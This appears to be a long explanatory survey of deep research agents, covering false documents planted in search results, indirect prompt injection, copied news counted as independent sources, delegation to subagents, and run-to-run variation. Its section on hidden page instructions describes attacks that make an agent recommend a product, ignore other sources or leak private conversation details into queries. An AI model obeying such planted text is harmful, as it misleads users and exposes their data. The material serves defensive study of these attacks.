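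False documents can also mislead agents that write long reports. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each on 100 research tasks. For each task, they had a model write documents supporting a false conclusion. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own. No reports failed without the documents, but 54.7% failed with one document, and adding up to four more raised the rate by only a few points. Gemini Deep Research's failure rate rose more with additional documents, from 27% with one to 54% with three, though it received them as supplied files because the researchers could not alter its search.

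Timing made the largest difference. Agents that saw the false documents before or during their research adopted the conclusion 40% to 44% of the time, compared with 85.5% when the documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report, too late for further checking. Documents that looked like research papers succeeded more often (61.0%) than social media posts (37.5%). Yet the same three models, with search, had classified every one of these documents as false when asked about it directly. The researchers kept only documents that all five of their checking models had rejected. In the middle of a long task, the models evidently didn't stop to check for falsehoods they could recognize.

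The studies seem to disagree about whether agents are more likely to believe a false page when it ranks first in the search results. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built an artificial web of 15,476 articles and put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it made almost the same number of tool calls (6.45 without the article and 6.61 with it). A small sample of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the article and 93% with it. Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents trust the first result too much, but they tested no other position. Zhu and colleagues found adoption rates of about 65% whether the false documents came first, last or in between, so it seems more likely that the agents would have believed the article anywhere on the results page.

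### Instructions hidden in pages

A page can also contain instructions aimed at the agent, an attack that researchers call indirect prompt injection. The user's request and the page's content both enter the model's context as text, and the model can mistake one for the other. An attacker might use text hidden from human readers to tell the agent to recommend a product, disregard other sources or put private details from the conversation into its next query.

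Developers train models to ignore commands in retrieved text and run filters to detect them, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Restricting what the agent can do is more dependable because it works even when nobody spots the attack. For example, an agent without email access cannot send an email. But a search agent has to send queries, and these can leak information. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents*, someone who sees only the query log can infer the purpose of the research and the answers to private questions. Agents that perform better tend to leak more because they put more context into each query. The safest course is to keep private material out of the context of any agent that reads the open web.

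None of this protects against a page that contains false statements but no commands. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues that used no hidden instructions, agents still adopted the false conclusion more than half the time. A person checking the page may also miss the problem, because a site can recognize a request from an agent and send it a different page from the one a person would see. Saving the text that the agent received lets a person check what the agent actually read, though it takes some storage.

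### Ten reports and one piece of evidence

Parallel agents can't catch one another's mistakes if they have all read versions of the same page. Suppose a bus company announces in March that Farrowgate's single fare will rise from $1.90 to $2.10 in July, but the city blocks the rise in June. Ten agents look up the fare, each opens a different page that repeats the March announcement, and all ten wrongly report a rise to $2.10.

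| Pages | Where the text came from | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's press release | The press release |
| 2–5 | A news agency's story about the release, reprinted by four newspapers | The press release |
| 6–7 | One article about the agency's story, shared by two papers with the same owner | The press release |
| 8 | A machine-written news site that names no source but repeats the release's figures and quotation | Probably the press release |
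| 9 | A travel blog that links to one of the newspapers | The press release |
| 10 | A forum post that links to the blog | The press release |

An eleventh page, the city's July fare table, gives $1.90. The ten pages that give the wrong fare all trace back to one press release, so the agent has to treat them as a single source and compare the release with the table on their merits. The table is newer and records the fare passengers actually pay, whereas the press release only records a plan.

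Copying on this scale is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so many copies' partners were missing. With the help of an AI assistant, they labeled 150 matched pairs: 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, eight reproduced a press release, one was an article that another site had republished, and 27 were false matches. In the Tencent runs, Zhao, Hao and colleagues found that 85 of the 256 correct answers (33.2%) supported a claim with several links that all went back to one origin.

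Smaller models are much more likely to accept a false claim when several outlets carry the same report. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people, backed either by one report or by three identical reports from different outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims with one report and 71% with three, and phi4's rate rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% with one report.

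*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models, some of them much stronger, on pairs of page collections about invented subjects, all written in the same neutral style. The two collections in each pair differed in just two citations, which determined whether the pages all led back to one origin or to two independent ones. A careful model should treat the claim as established much more often when there are two independent origins.

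| Model (data: Jiao and colleagues) | Treated as established, one origin | Treated as established, two origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

The first three models in the table clearly took the citations into account, and no other model came close. Sonnet had looked just as careful in an earlier test, where it never treated a weakly sourced claim as established. But the original page in that test was worded in a way that revealed its weakness, for example by describing a claim as a guess, and Sonnet was evidently reacting to that wording. All the pages in these tests also showed which other pages they cited, unlike the machine-written site in the Farrowgate example. On the real web, an agent would have to infer these connections from credits,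 dates, shared quotations and similar wording, and it would get some of them wrong.

An agent can work out that its pages share an origin and still fail to pass this on when it reports to another agent. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it recognized 97 of 100 weak or circular cases. They then had it write a briefing and answer from the briefing alone, and 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict on the source as a separate label cut that number to 3. With correct labels from a stronger model, four cheaper models accepted none of 400 weak claims and all 384 well-supported ones. But the cheaper models also followed wrong labels from a weaker model, accepting the weak claim in 159 of 164 cases. A subagent's report should therefore have a fixed field for the origin of each claim, and developers should choose a model that can fill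 it in accurately.

Adding a reviewer does not reliably stop a group of agents from accepting a rumor. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents read one shared feed and accepted a rumor more than half the time, whether the group decided by majority vote or by a judge that could see the original material. Agents can also make similar errors without reading copies of the same page. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that three agents that share a model family, document collection or search tool may supply much less independent information than a reader would expect from three separate messages.

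Medical reviewers have long had to deal with multiple papers that report the same trial. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing clinical research, tells them to link all such papers and treat the trial as the unit of evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that language models checking medical claims gave too much weight to several papers from one trial, even though they could recognize the connection.

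### What the remedies cost

**Source lists**, which limit the agent to approved sites or block known bad ones, are the simplest remedy. Listing sites by domain guards against imitation, since a fake newspaper can copy the real one's design but not its address. Lists can't catch an honest error on an approved site, such as the Corvane misprint, and a strict list excludes small sites that have correct information. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a chatbot that found and summarized a Turkish source, the only one that had debunked certain conspiracy theories. Blocking user-generated pages would also remove roughly a fifth of what the open research agents retrieved, including useful posts.

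A softer version lets the model give more weight to better sources. But Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repeating information from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. Their remedy reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

**Date checks** take little effort and would catch Brackwater's old fare table. But many pages have no date, and a recent date can mislead. If someone posts the $2.10 fare on a forum in August, the post is newer than Farrowgate's July table and still wrong. The agent needs to know when a fare takes effect, which is often harder to find than the page's date. A general preference for new pages also makes answers to historical questions worse, as with the statutes that had since been amended.

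**Preferring primary documents** means, for example, checking the fare table that a news story is based on. In *DRNOISE*, when the false page was present, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 64–67, but this result is optimistic because the researchers wrote those instructions knowing what the trap was. Zhu and colleagues tried a general verification prompt with DeerFlow, which cut the adoption of false conclusions from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. The rate was 20–58% when a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim, and 15–62% with both measures. For one of the three models, the combination was worse than either measure alone, perhaps because the checker searched the same contaminated collection and found the false documents again.

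Checking takes more searches and time, and some primary documents are hard to read or not online. Primary documents can also be wrong. The bus company's press release is the primary source for what the company planned, but the fare it lists is incorrect.

An agent can avoid counting copies as separate evidence by grouping copied reports and reading only one from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted true and false claims. When phi4 was given every report, it accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. When it was given one report per group, it accepted 9% of those spread by copying, 14% of those spread by machine rewriting, and 34% when the rewriter also invented details that made each version look like separate reporting. Grouping also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for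 Llama 3.2.

Those results depend on spotting the copies. A program that compared wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the machine rewrites. A second test, which checks whether a report adds names, dates or figures to an earlier one, caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports as a copy. But it recognized 17% of the articles that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add details. Neither test helps when two sites agree on a lie and write it up separately.

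Requiring two independent origins for every claim is a poor rule by itself. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues in which half of all true claims had only one source, the rule rejected half of the true claims and still accepted 57% of the copied lies, because one undetected copy among ten is enough to look like a second source. When 80% of true claims had a single source, the rule accepted only 22% of true claims. Telling a model that its reports share a source can also make it reject too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro, when told this, rejected every claim about the invented people, including the true ones.

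For the bus question, many correct fares will have a single origin because only the operator sets them. An agent could reasonably accept the operator's current fare table without a second origin. If it finds only news stories, it could look for a second origin and, if there isn't one, name the source in its answer.

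## Splitting a question among agents that work at the same time

An orchestrator that splits a question has to describe each part to a subagent and then work from the subagents' reports. Mistakes in either step can outweigh the savings in time and context.

### What each agent receives and returns

An orchestrator can divide a question by item, by topic or by type of source. The bus question divides naturally by city. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial task in which one subagent handled regulatory news, another handled company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. These parts can all start at once because none depends on another.

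The orchestrator then writes a task for each subagent. In LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, a subagent receives only this task by default. Developers can also choose a "fork" mode, in which the subagent inherits the orchestrator's whole conversation. The subagent is then less likely to misinterpret what the user wants, but its context also fills with material about the other parts of the question.

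A subagent may go through tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a report of only 1,000 to 2,000, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of Anthropic's advice to developers. If the subagent for Hallin could not open the current fare table and relied on an old news story, the orchestrator will know only if the subagent includes that in its report.

### How much time splitting saves

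Suppose each city takes five minutes on average. One agent that works through all eight in turn needs about 40 minutes. Eight subagents working at once will usually need more than five minutes, because the orchestrator has to wait for the slowest.

The length of that wait depends on how much the times vary. Assume that they follow an exponential distribution, in which most parts finish fairly quickly and a few take much longer. With eight subagents at work, the first finishes after 5/8 of a minute on average, the second after another 5/7 of a minute, and so on. When only one is left, it needs another five minutes on average. The total is

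5 × (1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 13.6 minutes

So eight subagents make the work about three times as fast. The speedup would be eightfold if every part took exactly five minutes, and less than threefold if a few slow websites caused longer delays than assumed. The calculation leaves out the time the orchestrator spends planning and writing.

The last two parts account for 7.5 of the 13.6 minutes of waiting, so a smaller team can be almost as fast. Under the same assumption, four subagents would need 15.4 minutes if each took a new city as soon as it finished one, but 20.8 minutes if all four had to finish before any could start a second city.

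The orchestrator could also stop waiting after a set time, but then it would often answer without some of the reports. With a ten-minute limit, it would have all eight reports only 31% of the time, and on average about one would be missing.

### How errors add up

If an answer has ten parts and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So about 40% of the answers would contain at least one error. For the whole answer to be right 95% of the time, each part would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

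This assumes the errors are independent. If one misunderstanding tends to spoil several parts of an answer at once, the errors will be concentrated in fewer answers, and more answers will be completely right.

A single agent that researches the same ten parts faces the same arithmetic. Splitting makes the answer worse only if it causes more errors in the parts or makes them harder to catch. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) argues that an orchestrator helps only as far as it can spot and remove errors. If it corrects a share *d* of them, and each of *n* parts is wrong with probability *p*, the chance that the whole answer is right becomes

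(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

Correcting half the errors would raise the 60% above to 78%. But many errors, such as Corvane's misprinted fare, can't be detected from a report.

Kim and colleagues report a much more alarming figure, an "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents that work separately and have their answers simply joined together. The figure for teams with an orchestrator is 4.4. Both figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. By the researchers' more direct measure, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

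*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) shows how often multi-part answers look finished but contain errors. It introduces Parallel WebBench, a set of 1,679 web questions. People wrote or checked 350 of these by hand so that each requires several related facts from different pages. The best model, a small one trained for this kind of task, gave a finished answer to 96.0% of 150 test questions but got everything right in only 33.3%.

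In 39 of the model's 100 imperfect runs, it stopped early with a partial answer. In 25 it kept repeating similar searches, and in 18 it found most of the facts but lost or muddled them when it wrote the answer (some runs had more than one of these problems). For example, a version of the model found different submission deadlines for different parts of a 2002 software conference, then gave October 21, 2001 as the deadline for all eight parts. Quadrupling the context size raised the share of finished answers to 99.3%, but the share of fully correct answers slipped to 32.0%.

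These agents worked alone, so the benchmark doesn't show whether splitting the question would have helped. Splitting might reduce early stopping, because each part would have its own agent, which could not move on to the write-up before researching that part. The orchestrator could still muddle correct reports when combining them.

### Anthropic's research system

The best-known case for subagents is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025. It describes a system with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that this system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Anthropic also planned to have agents work asynchronously, which could reduce the time they spend waiting for one another.

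Anthropic gave the example of a request for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* counts 65 such companies, so a single agent would need at least 65 searches in a row, plus several hundred more to sort out ambiguous names. Anthropic's orchestrator typically started three to five subagents, and the company said this could cut research time on complex questions by up to 90%.

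The 90.2% is a relative gain; a rise from 40 points to 76, for example, would be a gain of about 90%. The system also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The difference from a single research agent would be smaller, because such an agent also uses far more tokens than a chat. In one of Anthropic's analyses, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens, and a single agent allowed the same number might have closed part of the gap.

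More recent comparisons show smaller gains. The figures below are for BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard-to-find facts. They come from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and from R&D World's (2026) table of the company's later results.

| Model (data: Anthropic, R&D World) | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |

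BrowseComp and the internal test from 2025 are different tests, so we can't tell how much the advantage has shrunk. The newer gains also look small partly because single agents now answer most questions correctly, which leaves little room for improvement. Mythos 5 missed 12.0% of the questions when it worked alone and 6.7% when it worked in a team, a 44% reduction in errors.

### A test with small questions

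*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), the most careful test of delegation in ordinary fact-finding, found a less favorable result. It tested models on questions that each asked for up to five separate facts. The four datasets covered the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, countries' economic growth rates, and the launch years of products. Each dataset had one set of facts from before the models' knowledge cutoffs and one from after.

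The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open models (gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3). Each model answered the questions in four ways: from memory, as a single agent with a search tool, as an orchestrator that had to delegate every part, and as an orchestrator that could answer some parts from memory. Orchestrators could not search. Their subagents were copies of the same model, and each started with an empty context and returned only a final answer.

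| Set-up (data: Stojanovska and colleagues) | Accuracy on facts before the cutoff | Accuracy on facts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Forced delegation neither helped nor hurt on average for older facts, but it lowered scores by 9 percentage points for newer ones. Letting the orchestrator choose what to delegate did not help. Given the choice, the orchestrator answered 21% of the items from memory, sometimes wrongly. For example, gpt-oss-120b dated the novel *The Room on Rue Amélie* to 2021, but found the correct year, 2018, when it had to delegate.

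Results varied widely between models. GPT-5 was the best single agent, but forced delegation lowered its accuracy from 0.89 to 0.35 on recent growth rates and from 0.91 to 0.60 on recent books. Those two drops account for more than half of the average 9-point loss. Claude gained slightly on older facts and lost 5 or 6 points on newer ones. Qwen, the weakest single agent, did better with forced delegation in six of its eight tests, by as much as 25 points on recent products.

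The samples are small, with only 12 recent questions on Nobel laureates, 20 on books, and 30 each on growth rates and products. Qwen's single-agent accuracy on the recent Nobel questions was 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.53, so its 11-point gain from delegation may be due to chance. GPT-5's two large losses are much more convincing because the intervals with and without delegation don't overlap. The study is good evidence that delegation can seriously reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence of how large the loss would be for another model or subject.

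### How hand-offs go wrong

The orchestrators often added details to the tasks they wrote. When forced to delegate, GPT-5 nearly always told its subagents what kind of work an older title was, such as a novel or a film, and 93% of these labels were right. For the 2026 books, only 6% of the labels it added were right. In one case, the user asked about "The Night We Met", a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but GPT-5 asked a subagent for the release year of the Lord Huron song with the same title. The subagent answered 2015, which was correct for the song.

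The questions were part of the problem, because at least some of them listed titles without saying they were books. A model that didn't recognize a title had to guess or leave the type of work unspecified. Single agents also guessed, but they saw the search results and could notice when a guess was wrong. A subagent that gets a wrong description can't see the original question. When GPT-5 described another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, as a film, the correct book appeared three times in the subagent's search results. The subagent still answered 1913, and GPT-5 put that year in the final answer.

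Details that an orchestrator adds help when they are correct, so it should not remove them all. For instance, the author's name helped a subagent find the right book called *Sebring*. An orchestrator can include such details safely if it marks them as guesses and also passes on the user's exact words.

Subagents also failed to report problems with pages. An orchestrator looking up growth rates told a subagent to use the World Bank's site, which refused the request. The subagent did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending out similar tasks that were blocked in the same way. Across the study, single agents answered correctly on about 73% of items where a site had refused a request, compared with 54% when delegation was forced and 52% when it was optional. The affected items may have differed between set-ups, so lost error messages may explain only part of this gap.

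The researchers told subagents to report every page they couldn't open. On recent growth rates, this raised GPT-5's accuracy with forced delegation from 0.35 to 0.44, still less than half the 0.89 it scored as a single agent. It lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.64. The orchestrator evidently also has to respond correctly to failure reports, and one added instruction doesn't ensure that.

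An orchestrator may send a task out again even after an agent has answered it correctly. This happened with about 6% of correctly answered tasks on older facts and about 9% on newer ones. GPT-5 repeated tasks most often, up to 54% of those on older growth rates, though that figure includes tasks whose first answer was wrong. A second check can be worthwhile, but here the orchestrator often just repeated the work. Orchestrators rejected correct answers outright much less often. One received the correct year for *A Gathering of Shadows*, 2016, and rejected it because it "remembered" 2022.

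Orchestrators also sometimes gave several items to one subagent despite instructions to separate them. This happened in at most 4.5% of hand-offs, so it can't explain much of the lost accuracy. Agents repeated searches more often. Among consecutive searches for the same item, 7% were essentially identical with single agents and 11% with delegation. Telling the models not to repeat themselves made almost no difference.

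### Why the results differ

Anthropic's system used subagents to find the directors of 65 companies, a job that can overwhelm a single agent's context. Splitting the job among subagents reduces that load. The set-up in *Lost in Delegation* used subagents to find five publication years, which take up little context, so delegation helps little and the orchestrator still has to write five tasks correctly.

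The subagents' reports also differed. A summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens has room for evidence, doubts and a list of failed searches. Stojanovska and colleagues passed on only each subagent's final answer, which might contain little more than a year. That design is realistic for a simple tool, but it removes much of what an orchestrator would need to catch a mistake.

Anthropic built its system around one family of models and refined the instructions for it. Stojanovska and colleagues used short, general instructions for all four models, without stating the current date. They also told subagents not to search for answers they already knew, which is risky when a new book shares its title with an old song. Better instructions might have prevented some of the errors. Newer models may also delegate better. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports Anthropic's own assessment that Claude Opus 5 does.

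Finally, Anthropic's team could use far more compute than a chat does, while each of Stojanovska and colleagues' subagents could make only two searches and open three pages. A single agent with five books had ten searches and 15 page visits in total, and could use fewer on an easy book and more on a hard one. An orchestrator could assign a hard book to a new subagent, but that subagent had to start over.

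Kim and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of teamwork from the effect of a larger budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, and gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps. Here is how teams with an orchestrator compared with single agents:

| Type of task (data: Kim and colleagues) | Single agent's score | Relative change with an orchestrator |
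|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis benefited from being split up because agents could study news, filings and operations separately. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither job needed its own agent. The team used much of its budget on messages.

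On web research tasks with an equal budget, an orchestrator brought almost no benefit. Teams whose members discussed their findings directly did slightly better, at 34.7%. Agents that worked separately, with no one comparing their answers, did about 35% worse than a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents rarely helped once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task. This fits *Lost in Delegation*, where GPT-5 did well alone and lost the most, while Qwen often did badly alone and gained. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of cases on two benchmarks.

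But the researchers call the threshold a practical rule, not a universal law, and their full model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores. Command-line tasks fell below the threshold, yet scores dropped with an orchestrator. Claude Mythos 5 was far above it on BrowseComp and still gained more than five points from teamwork. The Mythos team may have had a larger total budget than the single agent. If so, the two findings are compatible, because teamwork can improve accuracy with a larger budget even when it would not with the same budget.

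### More queries without more agents

A single agent can do some of the same work in parallel by using fan-out queries. This avoids hand-off errors between agents, because the model that writes the queries also receives the question and all the results. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, fan-out queries saved about 40% of the time and 36% of the cost at roughly equal accuracy.

Making several search calls at once helped accuracy most when the agent had few steps. With a limit of ten steps, GPT-5 answered 44 of 100 BrowseComp questions correctly with one call per step and 56 with eight. With a limit of 25 steps, three calls per step raised the score from 55 to 68. Part of the benefit came from simpler queries. One question described a soccer match played between 1990 and 1994 by its Brazilian referee, yellow cards and substitutions. The agent with one call per step put nearly all of these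 details into a single query and found little. The agent with several calls per step searched separately for the matches of two Brazilian referees, one at the 1990 World Cup and one at the 1994 World Cup, and found the information it needed.

Lin and colleagues also varied the number of calls per step during a run. Gradually reducing it from three to one gave 74 correct answers, compared with 68 for a constant three and 63 for increasing from one to three. GPT-5 got 72 when it chose the number itself. With only 100 questions, these differences could be chance, but the order makes sense because an agent benefits from a broad search at first and later has more specific questions that depend on what it has found. The gains were smaller for two open models, one point for DeepSeek-V3.2 and three points for a version of Qwen3.

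This approach reaches its limit when the results no longer fit comfortably in one context. Eight fare tables would fit, but council minutes from 80 cities probably would not.

### When to split and what to hand over

An orchestrator should split a question only if the parts can be researched independently and one agent would run short of context or take too long. Otherwise, one agent that sends several queries at once is better. Developers can check whether splitting helps by giving a single agent and the team the same total budget on a sample of their own questions. If the single agent does about as well, subagents are worth using only for the time they save.

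By this rule, the eight-city question does not need subagents. If the user asked about 80 cities and wanted the reasons for each fare change, ten subagents could take eight cities each. Grouping the cities reduces hand-offs, and a subagent that learns how one transit agency publishes its fares can use that knowledge for the next agency.

Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a hand-off as a contract with four fields: the objective, the output, the tools and the boundaries, including a budget. The errors in *Lost in Delegation* suggest adding the user's original words and a clear separation between facts and guesses. A hand-off for Dunmere might look like this:

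| Field | Example | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The user's exact question | "Which of these eight cities raised bus fares in 2026, and by how much?" | The subagent answers a different question |
| This subagent's part | The single bus fare in Dunmere only | Two agents do the same work, or nobody does it |
| Shared definitions and today's date | A rise counts from the day passengers start paying it; today is December 5, 2026 | Subagents apply different rules |
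| Guesses, marked as such | The city council probably sets the fare (not checked) | A wrong guess steers the search |
| Tools and budget | Search and open pages; up to ten searches | The subagent stops too early or searches endlessly |
| What to return | Old fare, new fare, starting date, links with the exact supporting words, pages that would not open, and anything still uncertain | The orchestrator mistakes a gap for a finding, or loses the citation |

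The orchestrator should compare each report with the user's question before it uses the answer. If it has to reassign part of the question, the new task should include what the first subagent found and which pages failed. Otherwise the new subagent, which starts with an empty context, will probably try the same pages.

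## Measuring how far repeated runs disagree

A developer has to run an agent several times to see how much its answers vary. Ten runs of the eight-city question, with the same model and instructions, will often produce different answers. Some differences are harmless, such as links to different pages that both give Brackwater's new fare, but others matter, such as an answer that leaves out Glenport.

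### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program that runs the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks an unlikely token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs should in theory be identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that companies' APIs still return different text in practice. Its main explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), is that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the servers are. A different batch size can slightly change the rounding in the model's arithmetic, which is enough to change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely.

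The differences between runs can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents attempt 500 programming tasks ten times in each of twelve set-ups. Even at temperature 0, one agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

Changing search results are a second cause. A search engine can update its index between two runs, or a site can block one request and allow the next. When *TaxoBench* (2026) ran twelve models three times each on fixed material, the standard deviation of one main score was at most 0.43 percentage points. Scores varied more when agents had to find the material themselves. But runs of the same model can disagree even without searching. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three recent models repeatedly analyzed identical simulated data, and two runs of the same model reached different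 conclusions 12% to 20% of the time.

Small differences then grow because each step depends on the ones before. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, two runs wrote the same first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task.

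Search queries can have the same effect. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) added, removed or replaced one word in agents' queries, and the results often changed sharply. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 multi-part questions with a fixed set of documents. On about half of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B's runs diverged by the second step, meaning they took different actions. The model was right 71.7% of the time on those questions and 85.8% on the ones where its runs diverged later. Hard questions may cause both early divergence and errors, so this doesn't prove that early divergence lowers accuracy.

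Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied where repeated runs first diverge in a deployed agent that answers questions about software products. They ran each of 739 questions ten times, which gives 45 pairs of runs per question. In about a quarter of all pairs, the two answers differed in meaning. In 43.9% of those pairs, the runs first differed in their searches. The most common single cause, at 20.1%, was that one run sent more queries than the other in its first batch. For example, one run sent four queries about a product's usage reports and another sent three.

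A developer could fix the number of queries, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested whether that would make answers more consistent. They also traced only pairs whose answers differed. Pairs with matching answers may have started with different numbers of queries just as often, in which case the number would matter little.

### Working out the disagreement by hand

*Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement from 0 (every run gives the same result) to 1 (no two runs have anything in common). For answers, this is the fraction of pairs of runs whose answers differ. If three runs answer A, A and B, two of the three pairs differ, so the disagreement is 2/3. If nine of ten runs agree and one differs, 9 of the 45 pairs differ, so the disagreement is 0.2.

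For citations, the measure compares the number of shared pages with the number that each run cites:

disagreement = 1 − (pages cited by both) / √(pages cited by run 1 × pages cited by run 2)

Two runs that each cite three pages and share two therefore differ by 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If one run cites four pages, the other cites nine and they share three, they differ by 1 − 3/6 = 1/2. With more than two runs, the measure is the average over all pairs. Zhai and colleagues apply the same measure to findings (the separate factual statements in a report), after a language model has grouped statements that mean the same thing.

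Other studies use other formulas, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, divide the number of items two reports share by the number of distinct items across both. If two runs each cite three pages and have two in common, they cite four distinct pages, so their overlap is 2/4.

Pykälä and Kaski gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. The median overlap between two reports was 0.12 for the names they mentioned and just over 0.01 for their links. Each report typically cited about 79 pages, so two reports would share only one or two. Names from small, familiar categories, such as countries and known hacking groups, recurred more often than names of security products. They tested only one system with one broad prompt, and a narrow question would probably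 produce much more overlap.

### Adding randomness to one part at a time

Zhai and colleagues wanted to know which parts of an agent cause the most variation. They divide each step into querying (deciding what to search for), summarizing (condensing the results) and inference (working out what the agent now knows). The variation after a step is then a sum:

variation after the step = inherited variation + querying + summarizing + inference

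The inherited part comes from earlier steps and would remain even if the current step added no randomness.

These parts are hard to separate in an ordinary run, so the researchers raised the temperature to 0.5 or 1.0 in one part of the agent at a time and kept it at 0 everywhere else. They did this at the first, second or third step alone, or at all three. They used an open 30-billion-parameter model and ran each of 20 questions ten times in each condition. The search service, from You.com, is designed to return the same results for the same query. The table averages the disagreement over both temperatures. The rows for steps also average over the three parts, and the rows for parts also average over the different timings.

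| Where the randomness was added (data: Zhai and colleagues) | Answers | Findings | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Second step only | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Third step only | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| All three steps | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Querying | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Summarizing | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Inference | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

Randomness in the first step alone caused almost as much disagreement as randomness in all three. That makes sense, because a run that starts by misreading Dunmere's November vote as a fare rise may spend its later searches looking for the size of the rise. The steps ranked in the same order by effect for answers, findings and citations at both temperatures. Inference had the largest effect of the three parts, but its lead is small for an experiment with 20 questions. The results also lack a condition with every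 temperature at 0, so some of the disagreement may not come from the added randomness. Extra randomness did not reliably help or hurt accuracy, which ranged from 34% to 56%.

Gupta and colleagues recorded where runs first differed and found that it was most often in their searches. Zhai and colleagues measured how much the final reports changed and found that inference had a large effect. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. Search and inference also overlap, since an agent decides what to search for partly by reasoning about what it knows.

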